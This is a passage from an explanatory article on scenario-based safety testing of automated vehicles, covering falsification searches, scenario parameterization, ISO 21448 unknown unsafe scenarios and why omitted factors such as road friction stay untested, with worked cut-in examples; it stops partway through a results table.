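# Unknown unsafe scenarios and the limits of a chosen scenario parameterization

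## What does a scenario-based test campaign search?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Scenario-based testing is a common way to examine such a system before it goes into service. Engineers describe traffic situations, run most of them in a simulator and check whether the vehicle meets its safety requirements. Test drives alone are not enough. According to a RAND Corporation report cited in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022), it would take tens of billions of road miles to establish an acceptable level of safety.

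Before the first simulation runs, someone has to decide which features of a situation can vary. The speed of another car usually varies, but the amount of dirt on a camera lens usually doesn't. A feature that isn't made a variable keeps a single value however long testing continues, so developers may not discover a danger that depends on it until it occurs on the road. Engineers call such a case an unknown unsafe scenario.

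Simulation now matters to regulators too. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports.

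### Falsification in closed loop

Much of this testing takes the form of falsification: an automated search, usually in simulation, for an input or scenario in which a system breaks its safety requirement. The technique applies to cyber-physical systems generally, meaning systems in which software controls something physical, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the task as finding an

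x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Here x is a sequence of disturbances, which are things the surroundings do to the system. The simulation f turns x into a history of positions and speeds, and ψ is the set of histories that satisfy the requirement. An x that meets the condition is a counterexample. Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment otherwise fixed, so the search can change only the disturbances.

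The search is a loop. A simulator runs the system together with its surroundings, a monitor converts the safety requirement into a score for that run, and an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose the next test. The controller under test is often a learned one, such as a neural network trained on driving data. Engineers cannot formally prove large networks safe, so they treat them as black boxes, feeding in situations and observing the behaviour. They also test in closed loop, where the controller's output moves the simulated car, the movement changes what the sensors register next, and the controller responds to that. A small misjudgement early in a run can grow into a crash seconds later, which a test on isolated images would miss.

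*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tests a simulated car with an automatic transmission against the requirement that its speed not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score, which specialists call robustness, is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. A positive score is the margin by which the car stayed under the limit, and a negative score means the search has found a counterexample. Full throttle at the start and none later gave a peak speed of 119.6 and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gave a peak of 120.2, which broke the limit and ended the search. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run.

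Whether a search finds a violation depends heavily on the optimiser. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, random sampling never broke this speed limit in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best competing tool, FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the system and searches that, needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let a large language model propose the tests, with the input signals named in plain English, and it succeeded on the first simulation every time. Its results on learned controllers were mixed. It broke one requirement for a neural-network controller immediately in all ten attempts, another in only one attempt out of ten, and a requirement for a steam condenser under a recurrent neural network in none, within a cap of 100 simulations. FReaK broke the condenser requirement every time, after 45 simulations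 on average. So when a search finds no violation, a different optimiser may still find one.

A counterexample also reveals little about the other failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Some tools are designed to counter this, such as FalsifyAI, a tool for neural-network controllers that keeps tests that exercise new behaviour even when they produce no failure, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Corso and colleagues also separate falsification from two more demanding tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of any failure. Both require a model of how likely each disturbance is.

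### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

For road traffic, engineers describe the disturbances as scenarios. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail for these scenarios, and later work has largely kept their terms.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with named parameters and their ranges, in this case lane width, curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles along the lane. Engineers can add probability distributions, or conditions such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, and only concrete scenarios can be run.

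*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) defines the search space mathematically. A logical scenario has parameters α₁, …, αₙ with ranges V₁, …, Vₙ. The search space is the product V₁ × … × Vₙ, a box with one dimension per parameter. A concrete scenario is a point in this box, and adding a pass/fail criterion, such as "no collision", makes it a test case.

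Converting a scenario's description from words to numbers discards a lot of detail. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a reduced set of parameters for their own example. A fuller description of the truck alone could include its dimensions, weight and engine power.

The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, is far larger than any one such box. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes environment, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features among these conditions. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) treat the ODD as all possible combinations of all influential factors, such as sun angle and road friction, and say they know of no method to define an ODD completely.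 A manufacturer can therefore declare that its system copes with rain on motorways but test it in a logical scenario without rain.

### A car cuts in

The running example is a cut-in. The tested car, called the ego vehicle, is driving along a motorway when a slower car in the next lane moves over in front of it. The cut-in is one of three situations for which UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping systems, sets a benchmark. Suppose a team chooses three parameters, with the following made-up ranges, and starts a search.

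| Feature | Treatment in the search |
|---|---|
| Ego speed | varies from 60 to 120 km/h |
| Gap between the cars when the lane change starts | varies from 5 to 60 m |
| Lateral speed of the other car | varies from 0.3 to 2 m/s |
| Forward speed of the other car | constant 60 km/h, also after the lane change |
| Road surface | dry |
| Sensors | clean |
| Type of the other vehicle | standard passenger car |

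A rough calculation shows why an optimiser will soon move towards short gaps and high speeds. At an ego speed of 100 km/h, the ego vehicle closes on the other car at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The calculation assumes that the other car is already in the lane and that braking is immediate once it begins. One of the reference models in UNECE Regulation 157 allows 0.75 seconds for the reaction and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². The ego vehicle then closes 8.3 m while reacting and another 10.3 m while braking. From a gap of 30 m, the miss distance is about 11 m, but from 18 m the cars collide. With a learned controller, the optimiser may also find failures that no such formula predicts, for example at one particular lateral speed.

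Nobody discussed the lower four rows of the table. The simulator needs some value for road friction, and a dry road is the obvious default. The regulation's reference model also lets the braking force build up at a rate that assumes a road friction of 1.0. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, observe that the parameters in Regulation 157 are selected without further explanation, and that the same is true of many other studies. The European Commission's definition of critical scenarios mentions heavy rain and low sunlight that glares into cameras, but neither can occur in this three-dimensional box. Neurohr and colleagues write that optimisation can capture only those dangers that the parameters influence and the simulator computes accurately, and that holds for any optimiser.

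### Which features, what ranges, what form

Parameterization involves three decisions, and each can go wrong while the other two are sound.

The choice of features is the most visible of them. Other teams have chosen differently for the same manoeuvre. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) reproduces a list that includes the other car's final speed as a separate parameter, so the car can brake or accelerate during the scenario. That scenario also begins five seconds before the sideways movement, whereas the one in Regulation 157 begins with the lane change itself. What the simulator can represent also matters, because making rain a parameter has no effect if the simulated sensors and tyres work the same in the wet.

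Engineers often take parameter ranges from recordings, so a test campaign can vary the right parameter over too narrow a range. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) consists of scenarios from drone footage of German motorways. In the 38 scenarios where the vehicle ahead brakes, the hardest braking was 3.3 m/s². A team that set its range from this data would have stopped at little more than half the 6 m/s² that Regulation 157 specifies.

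Functional form, the easiest of the three to overlook, is the shape that a movement takes between the numbers that describe it: constant speed, constant deceleration, a straight or a curved path. The same dataset models each lane change as a sine curve, and the simulated car deviates sideways from the real one by 0.40 m on average. Test engineers simplify other inputs the same way. In the speed-limit example, seven values for the throttle and three for the brake represent 50 seconds of pedal movement, with smooth interpolation between them. This search cannot try a two-second jab at the brake, although braking is one of its variables.

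De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how much the form of the parameterization matters. They simulated recorded manoeuvres from German motorways, both as recorded and in several parameterized versions, using four models of a careful driver to control the ego vehicle. They then compared which runs failed, based on collisions and two measures of a near-collision. For cut-ins, giving the other car a constant acceleration instead of a constant speed brought the results closer to those of the recordings. Making the lane change instantaneous mostly moved the results further from those of the recordings, but this error was at least on the cautious side, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed tests that it had passed with the real movement.

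The results for a braking vehicle ahead are more worrying. In most of the comparisons, many failures disappeared when a simple linear or sinusoidal profile replaced the recorded braking, even though the simplified profiles kept the leading vehicle's initial speed, final speed and average deceleration. The scenario description included the braking, with values taken directly from the data, but the simulation still passed cases that it should have failed.

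### Why engineers parameterize at all

Replaying recorded traffic might avoid these losses, but recorded traffic is mostly uneventful. The motorway data that de Gelder and Op den Camp used contained no collisions or near-collisions, and none of their simulations would have ended in a crash at the recorded distances. To reach the dangerous cases, they had to vary one parameter even in these "non-parameterized" recordings, the headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front). They ran each of the 362 cut-ins at ten headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, which made 3,620 tests.

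Parameters also let engineers estimate how often a case occurs. A cut-in at 5 m adds more to overall risk if it happens every day than if it happens once in the life of a fleet. With a probability distribution over gaps and speeds, an analyst can weight each failure by its frequency. To get such a distribution from individual recordings, engineers must first choose which numbers describe them.

Each added parameter also multiplies the number of simulations needed. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 simulations with three parameters and ten billion with ten. Engineers reduce the number with importance sampling, which concentrates the simulations where failures are likely and corrects the statistics afterwards, but this too works only on a parameterized scenario. They also have reason to avoid adding parameters, because each new one makes the space harder to cover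 and the probability estimates less accurate. De Gelder and Op den Camp accept that a simpler parameterization may sometimes be preferable even if it agrees less well with the recordings. They suggest simulating unparameterized recordings as well, to monitor whether the simplification still holds, and they want Regulation 157 amended to require a justification for the choice of parameters.

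## What does ISO 21448 mean by an unknown unsafe scenario?

Carmakers already had an international safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262. It deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake, that stop the vehicle from doing what its designers intended. It assumes that the intended behaviour itself is safe.

That assumption doesn't hold for every system. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explains that a vehicle relying on sensors to understand its surroundings can behave dangerously even when it has none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), gives the example of a person on a skateboard. A detection algorithm registers the person as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. The car may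 not brake, even though nothing in it has broken.

Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses of this sort. Zhang and colleagues write that automated driving is prone to them because no specification covers the nearly infinite set of conditions on the road, and because functions that learn from examples have performance limits that developers can't entirely remove. The standard doesn't cover cyberattacks or harm from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a laser sensor.

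### From a weakness to an injury

The standard describes a chain that leads to harm, starting with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or technical performance. ISO (2022) gives the examples of an incomplete rule for the distance to the vehicle in front and a sensor with limited range. Such a weakness can have no effect on a car for years, until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scenario, and it can consist of several circumstances that build up gradually.

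One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. Other components may correct the wrong output. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that if glare hides the car ahead from a camera for a single frame, the tracking software will very likely fill the gap. If nothing corrects the mistake about the sign, the car brakes hard for no reason. This is the unsafe behaviour, which the standard calls "hazardous". It injures someone only in certain situations, such as when another car is following too closely to stop in time.

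Harm depends on both the triggering condition and the situation in which the car misbehaves, and the two can be related. Heavy rain, for example, can blind a camera and also lengthen the stopping distance of the car behind. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) states that developers must account for this dependence when they argue that risk is low because a situation is rare.

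A car can also behave unsafely by failing to act. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) describe an automated car behind a truck with sheets of ice on it. The car's sensors have a limited ability to observe the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car doesn't increase its distance. The designers also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. This insufficiency of specification has no effect until the ice comes off.

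Putze and colleagues also found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. The diagrams explain hazardous behaviour in terms of those same three concepts, which makes the explanation circular. They propose starting from harm, meaning injury to people. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Until ISO adopts a similar definition, two companies can draw the line between safe and unsafe differently and both claim to follow the standard.

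### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The 2022 text replaces the 2019 terms "safe" and "unsafe" with "not hazardous" and "hazardous", but numbers the four resulting categories the same way.

| Area | Scenarios | Task for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | Maintain or enlarge the area |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Evaluate the risk explicitly; improve the function or restrict its use |
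| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Search with an acceptable level of effort, move every discovery to Area 2, and argue that the remaining risk is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | None; the 2019 text includes the area only for completeness |

Areas 2 and 3 call for different kinds of evidence. A developer can run a known scenario and change the design in response, but evidence for Area 3 has to be indirect because no one can run a scenario that hasn't been thought of. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the 2022 text requires explicit evaluation for known scenarios and statistics-based testing for unknown ones.

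*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of work in ISO 21448. Developers specify the system (Clause 5), identify the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable (Clause 6), and then look systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (Clause 7). If they have to modify the design (Clause 8), they start again from the specification. Otherwise they plan the tests (Clause 9), evaluate known scenarios (Clause 10) and unknown ones (Clause 11), decide on release (Clause 12) and monitor the vehicles in service (Clause 13).

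An omitted factor can be discovered during the analysis under Clause 7, during the exploration under Clause 11, or on the road after release. For Clause 11, ISO recommends long-term fleet testing and exploring real traffic. Another option is to vary scenario parameters systematically or at random, but someone must first choose the parameters.

### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

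Work on the document started in 2016, according to Putze and colleagues. The 2019 version was a "publicly available specification", a preliminary type of ISO document. It was meant mainly for systems such as emergency braking, and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises the driving. Developers could consider it for higher levels, with the warning that they might need additional measures.

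In June 2022, ISO expanded its 2019 specification into a full standard and extended the scope to all levels of automation. The committee also revised the definitions, replacing "triggering event" with "triggering condition", and added Clause 13 on vehicles in service. Under this clause, developers must plan before release how they will detect the unknown scenarios they missed.

The standard also has some legal weight. UN Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues add that under a German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, compliance with the standard is enough for a safety assessment to count as state of the art.

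ISO 21448 is being revised, but the 2022 edition remains the published one. Work on the revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. On 3 July 2026 ISO began studying a working draft, which is an early stage.

### Unknown factors and unknown combinations

The four areas don't distinguish between two kinds of unknown unsafe scenario, and the difference matters a great deal for simulation. Zhang and colleagues, following an annex to the 2019 specification, treat a scenario as a combination of influential factors, such as heavy rain, glare or a sudden cut-in. A dangerous scenario can then be unknown because it contains a factor nobody has identified, or because it combines known factors in a way nobody has examined.

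In the cut-in search, an unknown combination might be an ego speed of 97 km/h, a gap of 24 m and a lateral speed of 1.7 m/s. The simple braking calculation predicts no collision for this combination, but a learned controller might respond incorrectly to it. An optimiser can reach it because all three values lie within the ranges being searched.

Now suppose a sheet of ice slides off the other car's roof as it changes lanes, and nobody on the team has thought of ice. The ice is an unknown factor. No setting of the three parameters produces it, and it isn't among the features the team held constant.

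A slippery road falls in between. Engineers know that roads can be slippery, but in the example the surface is always dry. Suppose the real road allows a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s² instead of 6. At an ego speed of 100 km/h and a gap of 30 m, the ego vehicle still closes 8.3 m while reacting, but it would now close another 24.7 m while braking to the other car's speed. The total of 33 m exceeds the gap, so the cars collide. On the dry road, the same three values left a miss distance of 11 m, so the search recorded this point as a pass.

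The search space includes a combination of known factors only if every one of those factors is a parameter. The search can't vary a factor that isn't a parameter, whether or not the team knows about it. The team can add a known factor such as road friction, provided the simulator models it properly, but it has to discover an unknown factor before it can add it.

The slippery road also shows that a point in the box only partly describes a scenario in ISO's sense. ISO's description of a scene can include weather, lighting, road quality and tyre pressure. The point "100 km/h, 30 m, 0.9 m/s" therefore covers many scenarios, some in Area 1 and others possibly in Area 3.

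Tools that report Area 3 discoveries usually find new combinations of known conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one that turns triggering conditions such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages into simulated layouts. If a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the system flags an Area 3 scenario. Engineers then move it to Area 2 and, once they have dealt with the problem, to Area 1. This is a proper use of the standard's scheme, but the simulation revealed an unsafe arrangement of conditions that were already on the list.

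There seems to be less research on unknown factors. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reports finding no existing approach that helps to identify and validate new scenario factors relevant to SOTIF. This claim deserves some caution because the paper proposes such an approach itself. Zhang and colleagues' review of 86 studies can't be used to check the claim, because they excluded papers that focus on identifying influential factors. Their survey is mainly a guide to finding dangerous cases once the factors are known.

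### Known to whom, and unsafe for which software?

Whether a scenario is known depends on which organisation is assessing it. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, observe that every manufacturer or testing organisation may have its own database of known scenarios. A sensor supplier might know that a certain wet surface causes errors in its radar while the carmaker does not. The same scenario is then in Area 2 for the supplier and in Area 3 for the carmaker.

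It also isn't clear what the owner has to know. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes "known" to mean knowing beforehand whether a scenario occurs in operation. On this reading, a cut-in on a wet road is known to everyone. A developer could still be unaware that the system fails there, and this ignorance leads to accidents. For their review, Birkemeyer and colleagues counted a scenario as known if it came from real observations, an existing database or expert design. They accept that an optimiser can start from a known logical scenario and reach an unknown concrete one. For a safety argument, it is more useful to ask whether anyone has identified the unsafe behaviour, since a scenario in a database may never have been simulated.

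The size of an area is harder to define. The 2019 text suggests thinking of it as the proportion of scenarios that fall within the area, and calls for an argument that Areas 2 and 3 are "sufficiently small". In the 2022 text, Reichenbächer and colleagues report, size means the number of scenarios, not their risk, which also depends on probability and severity. But a box with continuous parameters contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, so counting them can't measure its size.

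Measuring lengths or volumes instead gives arbitrary answers. For the cut-in on a dry road at an ego speed of 100 km/h, the simple calculation predicts a collision for any gap below 18.6 m, so the unsafe part makes up 25% of the range of gaps from 5 to 60 m. An engineer could equally well describe the same cases by the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. The unsafe part would then make up 80% of the range.

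A probability distribution over scenarios removes the ambiguity. If p(s) is the probability density with which traffic produces scenario s, and A₃ is the set of unknown unsafe scenarios, the weight of Area 3 is

P(A₃) = ∫ p(s) ds, taken over all s in A₃.

This number stays the same when the engineer switches from gaps to inverse times, as long as p is converted correctly. A bruise and a death contribute equally to it, so a risk calculation also needs severity. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that the standard provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of them at Mercedes-Benz, plan to derive the distribution from production vehicles, but in 2024 they still considered how to represent correlations between parameters an open question. Even a perfect distribution over ego speed, gap and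 lateral speed would give no information about the ice sheet, so any estimate for such cases has to come from information beyond those three parameters.

Birkemeyer and colleagues stress that whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the system under test. Suppose an update fixes late braking in cut-ins but makes the car brake for shadows under bridges. The cut-ins move to Area 1, while the bridges, which were safe under the old software, become unsafe without anyone knowing. Retraining a neural network can change its response to many inputs at once, so tests that the old version passed are weak evidence about the new version until developers repeat them. Under Clause 13, new traffic rules or environmental conditions can also be reasons to reconsider the risk of a car whose software has not changed. Anyone who assigns a scenario to one of the four areas therefore needs to record the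 software version and the date.

### How well does scenario generation meet the standard?

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles published before 2023 and derived two requirements from the standard. Generated scenarios should cover the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the set of hazardous scenarios, especially unknown ones. The reviewers concluded that existing techniques don't meet these requirements.

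None of the automated approaches covered every element likely to matter on real roads. The missing elements were quite ordinary and included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light. The approaches focused mostly on moving road users. Optimisation-based techniques were good at producing hazardous scenarios but dealt almost entirely with this one layer of the scene. Techniques that combine building blocks covered the layers more evenly but did not deliberately look for failures.

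The verdict depends partly on how strictly one reads the standard. ISO 21448 calls for sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space, and Birkemeyer and colleagues consider complete coverage of the real world infeasible, though they think a limited operational design domain is manageable. Their list of missing elements is persuasive whatever the standard requires. They compiled it from their own expert knowledge, so it contains factors that people already knew about but the generators left out. It can't include factors that they didn't think of.

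*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 and collects the limitations that the researchers acknowledged. Several methods had not gone beyond a single use case or a proof of concept. One study of how weather affects camera detection dealt only with fog. Another relied on an accident database limited to Germany, and a dataset built for SOTIF might not include all rare traffic situations. These limitations are self-reported, not measured, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk the gaps leave. Patel and colleagues also found that several methods depend on expert knowledge, so their results vary with the context and the people who apply them.

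## Why does a clean search leave omitted factors untested?

Let x be the parameters that a search varies, such as ego speed, gap and lateral speed in the cut-in. Let z be a factor that the team left out, such as road friction. The simulator holds z at one default value, z₀, in every run. Zhang and colleagues call such fixed values "assumed parameters" and call the ones that a search optimises "parameters of interest".

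The outcome of a run, f(x, z), depends on both the searched parameters x and the omitted factors z. On the road, any x can occur with many different values of z, but the search covers only the pairs (x, z₀), a slice of this larger space. If the team tried every possible x, it would know f(x, z₀) everywhere but have no information about f(x, z) at any other z, unless it had a separate reason to think the outcomes are related. A better optimiser or a longer campaign only examines the same slice more thoroughly. In the slippery cut-in, 100 km/h with a 30 m gap is a single point x, with a miss distance of 11 m at one value of z and a collision at another.

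### One cut-in search, two simulators

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous cut-ins with Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that also runs on a test car at the University of Tartu. The search varied four parameters: the ego vehicle's target speed, the distance at which the cut-in starts, its duration and the difference in speed. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their course and speed.

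The team ran this search in two simulators. The detailed one, CARLA, simulates a laser scanner and the physics of a rigid vehicle body. The simple one gives the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and moves the car with a basic steering formula. Perception error is therefore an omitted factor in the simple simulator, with z₀ equal to no error.

Six 2.5-hour searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that the detailed simulator, CARLA, confirmed. Six searches of the same length in CARLA ran only 1,920 tests but found 772 failures. The simulators differ in both perception and physics, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the simple simulator to miss the failures. CARLA also omits many factors.

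Sorokin and colleagues then built a method that predicts, for each scenario, whether the simulators will agree, and uses the simple one if so. The method still missed failures. They took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed in a motorway lane-change scenario with a different driving system. Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but their precision and recall figures imply the reverse, so it is unclear which error was more common overall.

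### How much risk fits outside the slice

Let P(z₀) be the share of real cut-ins in which the omitted factor has its default value. The overall probability of failure then has two parts:

P(fail) = P(z₀) · P(fail | z₀) + P(z ≠ z₀) · P(fail | z ≠ z₀).

A test campaign provides evidence about P(fail | z₀) only. For all the team knows, the system fails every time z takes another value, so the last probability could be as high as 1. That gives an upper bound:

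P(fail) ≤ P(z₀) · P(fail | z₀) + P(z ≠ z₀).

For example, z could be road friction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 98% of cut-ins happen on a dry road, where the system never fails, and that it fails in 30% of the other 2%. The true failure rate is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, or about one cut-in in 167.

The team doesn't know this, and it runs 10,000 randomly chosen cut-ins on a dry road without seeing a failure. If the failure rate on dry roads were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The team can say with 95% confidence that the dry rate is at most 0.03%. But the bound for all roads is 0.98 × 0.03% + 2%, or about 2.03%. The true rate is well within that bound, but it is 20 times the 0.03% that the team might report.

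More dry tests would barely lower the overall bound. A million without a failure would reduce the dry bound to 0.0003% and leave the overall bound at 2.0003%. But 500 tests drawn from cut-ins on all surfaces, in a simulator that models friction properly, would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Friction varies continuously, so z₀ has to represent a range of values. UN Regulation 157's reference model assumes a friction coefficient of 1.0, whereas *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) uses 0.8 for dry asphalt. A team that simulates only 1.0 but applies its 98% figure to all dry roads is already extrapolating.

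The 0.03% also depends on how the team chose its tests. The calculation holds only if the team drew them at random, matching how often each scenario occurs on dry roads. A falsification search chooses each test in response to earlier results, so 10,000 clean tests from an optimiser don't support the same figure. They may well be better evidence, if the optimiser searched where failures seemed likely, or worse, if it stayed in one small part of the parameter space, but the formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

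Random sampling in a simulator also cannot reveal the effect of a factor the simulator omits, as a worked example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) illustrates. A tester observes 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 1,415 in 50,000 simulated ones (2.8%). The simulations estimate the simulator's near-miss rate to within about 0.15 percentage points, but the road rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 5%. If rain causes near misses and the simulator has no rain, more simulations will make the estimate of the simulator's rate more precise without accounting for the near misses that rain causes on the road.

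Friction is an easy case because weather records and road surveys can supply a value for P(z₀). Nobody can look up P(z₀) for a factor that nobody has recognised, such as the sheet of ice on the other car's roof. The only safe value for P(z ≠ z₀) is then 1, and the bound no longer excludes anything. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes a related point about failures that have not yet appeared in testing: without assumptions about the inputs, any limit on their probability that testers set before seeing data has to be 1.

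### Noise, narrow ranges and tidy movements

Instead of fixing an omitted factor, some simulators draw its value at random in each run, as they often do for sensor noise. The dangerous value can then occur, but a single run at each x will usually miss it. Suppose a wet road comes up in 2% of runs and causes a crash at one particular x. A run there passes 98% of the time, and the team would need 149 runs at that point for a 95% chance of seeing the crash. After one passing run, though, the optimiser records a good score and moves to other points. An engineer who sees the crash may also dismiss it as a glitch if a rerun passes.

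One remedy is to search over the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. The lane-change scenario in *SimFusion* has a seed from 0 to 99 for the behaviour of the surrounding cars, and the search treats it as a parameter, which makes failures repeatable. An optimiser still can't gradually approach a seed that causes a failure, because the result for seed 41 gives no information about seed 42.

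The bound also applies when a parameter's range is too narrow, if P(z ≠ z₀) is replaced by the share of traffic outside the range. If 1% of real cut-ins start at gaps under 5 m, the search in the running example leaves that 1% unexamined. Some teams narrow ranges deliberately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits each scenario to human driving data, partly to exclude settings in which no vehicle could avoid a collision. Excluding these settings is fair to the vehicle under test, but such situations still occur on the road, and which ones are unavoidable depends on the friction and braking power the testers assume.

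A factor may also be a parameter in one scenario and a constant in another. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists road friction among the key parameters for emergency braking but not for cut-ins, where it lists the lateral gap, longitudinal gap, relative velocity and timing. A team that worked from these lists would test hard braking on ice but run its cut-ins at the default friction. The framework has a separate low-friction scenario, so its developers clearly considered friction.

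Simplified movement can mislead a system in training as well as in testing. *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles* (2024) describes a simulation that keeps every car in the exact centre of its lane except during lane changes. A cut-in detector trained in this simulation would treat every slight drift as the start of a lane change. It would always be right in the simulation, but real cars also drift from side to side while staying in their lanes.

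There is no single correct set of numbers for describing a lane change. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* records the other car's speed and timing at several control points, including the start and end of the sideways movement, whereas Regulation 157 assumes one constant speed. Mammen and colleagues instead trained a neural network on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways to compress each one into ten numbers. They then tested how well those numbers predict the quantities in a standard description, which divides a manoeuvre into three phases, each with its own acceleration and duration.

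A simple linear formula predicted the speeds and lateral positions at the start and end well (R² of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but predicted the durations of the phases poorly (R² of 0.11 or less). Mammen and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents continuous motion rather than three separate phases. But the network may also have stored the timing in a less linear form, since a more flexible formula recovered some of it (R² of 0.46 to 0.66). The result doesn't show that the three-phase description is wrong, but the phases seem to reflect the modeller's choices more than the start and end points do.

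### Recorded manoeuvres against their simplified versions

De Gelder and Op den Camp compare recorded and simplified manoeuvres in all three benchmark situations in Regulation 157. These are the cut-in, the cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one), and braking by a leading vehicle.

They treated each vehicle in the motorway recordings in turn as the ego vehicle, which produced 109,986 data sets. From these they kept the more demanding manoeuvres: 362 of 2,992 cut-ins, 819 of 3,069 cut-outs, and 482 of 20,351 cases of a braking leader. A cut-in qualified if the other car was at least 5% slower and less than two seconds ahead. A braking case qualified if the leader decelerated at more than 2 m/s². They ran each manoeuvre at ten headways, so they tested every driver model on 3,620 cut-ins, 8,190 cut-outs and 4,820 braking cases.

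Two of the four driver models, Reg157 and the Careful and Competent Human Driver Model (CCHDM), wait until the time to collision is below a threshold and then brake hard, Reg157 at 6 m/s² and CCHDM at up to 7.59 m/s². The other two, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), respond to the safety distance and so brake earlier, though FSM brakes only gently. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision when the other vehicles moved as recorded.

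| Situation | Runs per model | Reg157 | CCHDM | RSS | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 266 | 387 |
| Cut-out | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 21 | 23 |
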